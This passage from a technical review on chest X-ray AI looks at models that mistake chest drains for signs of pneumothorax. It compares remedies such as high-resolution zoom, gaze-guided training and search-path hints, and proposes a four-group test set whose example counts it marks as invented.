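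Focusing a model on the lungs is also a poor way to separate trapped air from chest drains, because most of a drain lies over the same part of the film. If the software traces the edge of a collapsed lung, the mask may even exclude the trapped air. The model would then give less weight to the air and more to any drain that crosses the lung.

### Zooming in on suspicious areas

Shrinking a film can erase a pleural line. *Seeing What Matters* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents LePaX, a report generator that processes a few areas at higher resolution. A small network uses the shrunken film to estimate where more detail would be useful. LePaX then cuts five squares of 384 by 384 pixels from a film of up to 1,920 by 1,920 and adds their details to the matching parts of the overall image. The language model still receives 128 image tokens, so the time per report rises only from 2.3 to 2.7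 seconds.

The selection network learns partly from a disease classifier's Grad-CAM maps and partly from whether its choices improve the report. The table gives the results of several versions on MIMIC-CXR.

| Version | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Shrunken film only | 0.237 |
| With randomly chosen squares | 0.243 |
| With squares chosen by Grad-CAM | 0.251 |
| With learned selection | 0.253 |

Random squares accounted for more than a third of the gain, and adding learned selection to Grad-CAM made almost no difference. BLEU-4 rose, but it can fail to reflect a change in diagnosis. RadGraph F1 also rose, from 0.319 to 0.346.

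Recall matters more for omissions. LePaX named 47.9% of the findings in the radiologists' reports, compared with 54.6% for DART, an earlier generator. LePaX had higher precision (59.5% against 52.0%), so it may have left out more of the uncertain findings. The paper does not report recall for the version without high-resolution squares, so the effect of the zoom on missed findings is unknown.

LePaX also chooses where to zoom from a shrunken film, on which a faint pleural line may be too indistinct for the selection network to detect. A drain would be easier to detect. In some of the published examples, training on whole reports made the network better at locating medical devices. That should help with describing tubes, but it could use up squares needed to show a faint pneumothorax.

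### Learning from radiologists' gaze

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like Radiologists*, use eye-tracking to train CoGaze, an image encoder for classification and report writing. The recordings show where radiologists looked as they described an X-ray aloud. The team turns the gaze for each passage of speech into a heatmap, keeps the strongest quarter of its non-zero values, and rescales them to add up to 1. CoGaze computes its own map from the similarity between the passage and each part of the X-ray, and training penalizes differences between the two maps.

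If *G* is the gaze map, *S* the model's map and *M* their average, the penalty is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(*G*, *S*) = ½ KL(*G*, *M*) + ½ KL(*S*, *M*),

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero when the maps match. Because the heatmap belongs to a particular passage, a radiologist's gaze at a drain should mostly teach the model about the words for the drain, not about the word "pneumothorax". CoGaze needs no gaze data once training is over.

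Only 1,711 of the 240,422 training images, or 0.7%, had gaze data. Adding the gaze penalty to a basic version of the model raised its F1 over the 14 labels from 0.507 to 0.522. The five-disease F1, which excludes devices and pneumothorax, rose from 0.553 to 0.568, so better descriptions of devices can't explain the whole improvement.

The complete model scored 0.525 with the full set of gaze data but 0.489 with gaze data for only 18 images, which is below the 0.507 that the basic version reached with none. The two versions differed in other ways, but the comparison shows that something other than gaze could easily produce an effect of this size. CoGaze also classified pneumothorax on SIIM-ACR with an F1 of 97.4%, the same as the competing model AFLoc. The researchers didn't separate films with chest drains from those without, and the published maps that highlight the pleural edge are only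 selected examples.

CheXthought tests more directly whether attention data changes what a model relies on. Sharma and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-VL-8B on radiologists' spoken reasoning and another on the same reasoning plus the accompanying cursor positions. They made Grad-CAM maps for both versions on 300 new films and correlated the maps with the radiologists' attention.

Adding the cursor positions lowered the average correlation from 0.083 to −0.004. Agreement improved for consolidation and atelectasis but fell for pneumothorax and several other findings. Both averages are close to zero, so neither version's maps resembled the radiologists' attention. Grad-CAM may also have failed to show what the models were using.

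CoGaze applies a penalty directly to its map, while the CheXthought model received the positions as coordinates. This difference matters because a model can learn to write plausible coordinates without using the parts of the image they mark for its diagnosis.

The version with cursor positions was still more accurate, at 62.7% compared with 52.3% on 600 films from other collections. Most of the gain came from normal films, where accuracy rose from 55.7% to 71.0%. On films with disease, it rose from 49.0% to 54.3%. When the team blacked out the relevant area, the two versions still reported the finding in 4% and 6% of cases, a difference that could be due to chance. When given no film, both versions described disease every time.

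Sharma and colleagues also tried giving models a radiologist's search path as a written hint, without retraining them. They tested this on films with disease where a model had at first found nothing correct. A narrow search path led Qwen3-VL to find disease on 70% of these films, compared with 12% for randomly placed points. For MedGemma 1.5, the figures were 76% and 41%. On normal films the models had read correctly without the hint, the narrow path added 0.3 to 0.5 false findings per film.

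MedGemma's high figure with random points shows that much of its improvement didn't depend on expert guidance, which is why the control was necessary. If the expert paths came from radiologists reading the same films, the paths may also have pointed to the disease. A hospital would then need a radiologist to search each film before the software could help.

### What the remedies need and how researchers tested them

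| Remedy | Extra data for training | Extra input at use | Results for cases without a drain | Test for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines of the air | Hand-drawn outlines | None | Yes, 170 cases | No, classification only |
| Corrected scores | Drain labels | Drain status | Only against healthy films with a drain | No, classification only |
| Penalty on tube features | Drain labels, at least for choosing settings | None | Part of a worst-group score, 25 cases | No, classification only |
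| Lung and heart masks | Outlines of lungs and heart | None | No | Only through F1 scores |
| High-resolution squares | Maps from a disease classifier | Full-size film | No | Overall recall |
| Gaze-guided training | Eye-tracking | None | No | Overall recall |
| Search-path hints | None | Search path | No | Yes, on films the model had missed |

Drain labels are the easiest of these to collect because people without medical training can supply them, though with some errors. Outlines take more skill to draw, but they show the model which part of the image it should have used. Of the remedies in the table, outlines have the best evidence for patients without a drain.

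Whole-report scores count devices and diseases together, so a report generator can raise its overall recall by naming more tubes while missing just as many pneumothoraces. A useful trial would report pneumothorax recall separately for X-rays with and without a chest drain.

### A test set with four groups

To show that a remedy works, researchers need films for all four combinations of disease and device, with one film per patient. They should run the old and new models on the same films, with each model's threshold fixed in advance on other patients. Radiologists should confirm each pneumothorax with CT or later films where possible, and a person should check each film for a drain.

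Suppose the old model finds 50% of undrained pneumothoraces and the new one, with the remedy, finds 70%, with 25% of cases found only by the new model and 5% only by the old. About 57 undrained cases would then give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Rounding up to 60 films per group gives a test set of 240. The counts in the table are invented, and the confidence intervals are approximate.

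| Group (60 films each) | Flagged by old model | Flagged by new model | Newly flagged / no longer flagged | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 30 | 42 | 15 / 3 | +20 (+7 to +33) |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 57 | 54 | 1 / 4 | −5 (−12 to +2) |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 27 | 12 | 2 / 17 | −25 (−38 to −12) |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 3 | 4 | 3 / 2 | +2 (−6 to +9) |

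The new model finds more untreated pneumothoraces and raises fewer false alarms on healthy lungs with a drain. Lowering the old model's threshold could not produce this pattern, because a lower threshold can only add flags. With 25 films per group, as in the two 2026 classifier trials, the interval for the first row would run from about 0 to 40 points. Detecting a gain of 10 points, with 15% of cases newly found and 5% lost, would take about 155 undrained cases.

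The last row shows the main weakness of such a small set. Its 60 films can't rule out a 9-point increase in false alarms, which would be a heavy burden in a hospital where most patients have neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. Healthy films without a drain are easy to find, and 600 of them would narrow the interval to roughly −1 to +4 if the rates stayed the same. The Munich set is already large enough, with at least 170 films in every group and 2,009 healthy films without a drain.

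The same films can test a report generator. A film counts as flagged if the report says a pneumothorax is present, and mentions of the drain are counted separately. If the new model mentions just as many drains and more of the undrained pneumothoraces, the remedy has reduced the omission without making the model worse at describing devices.
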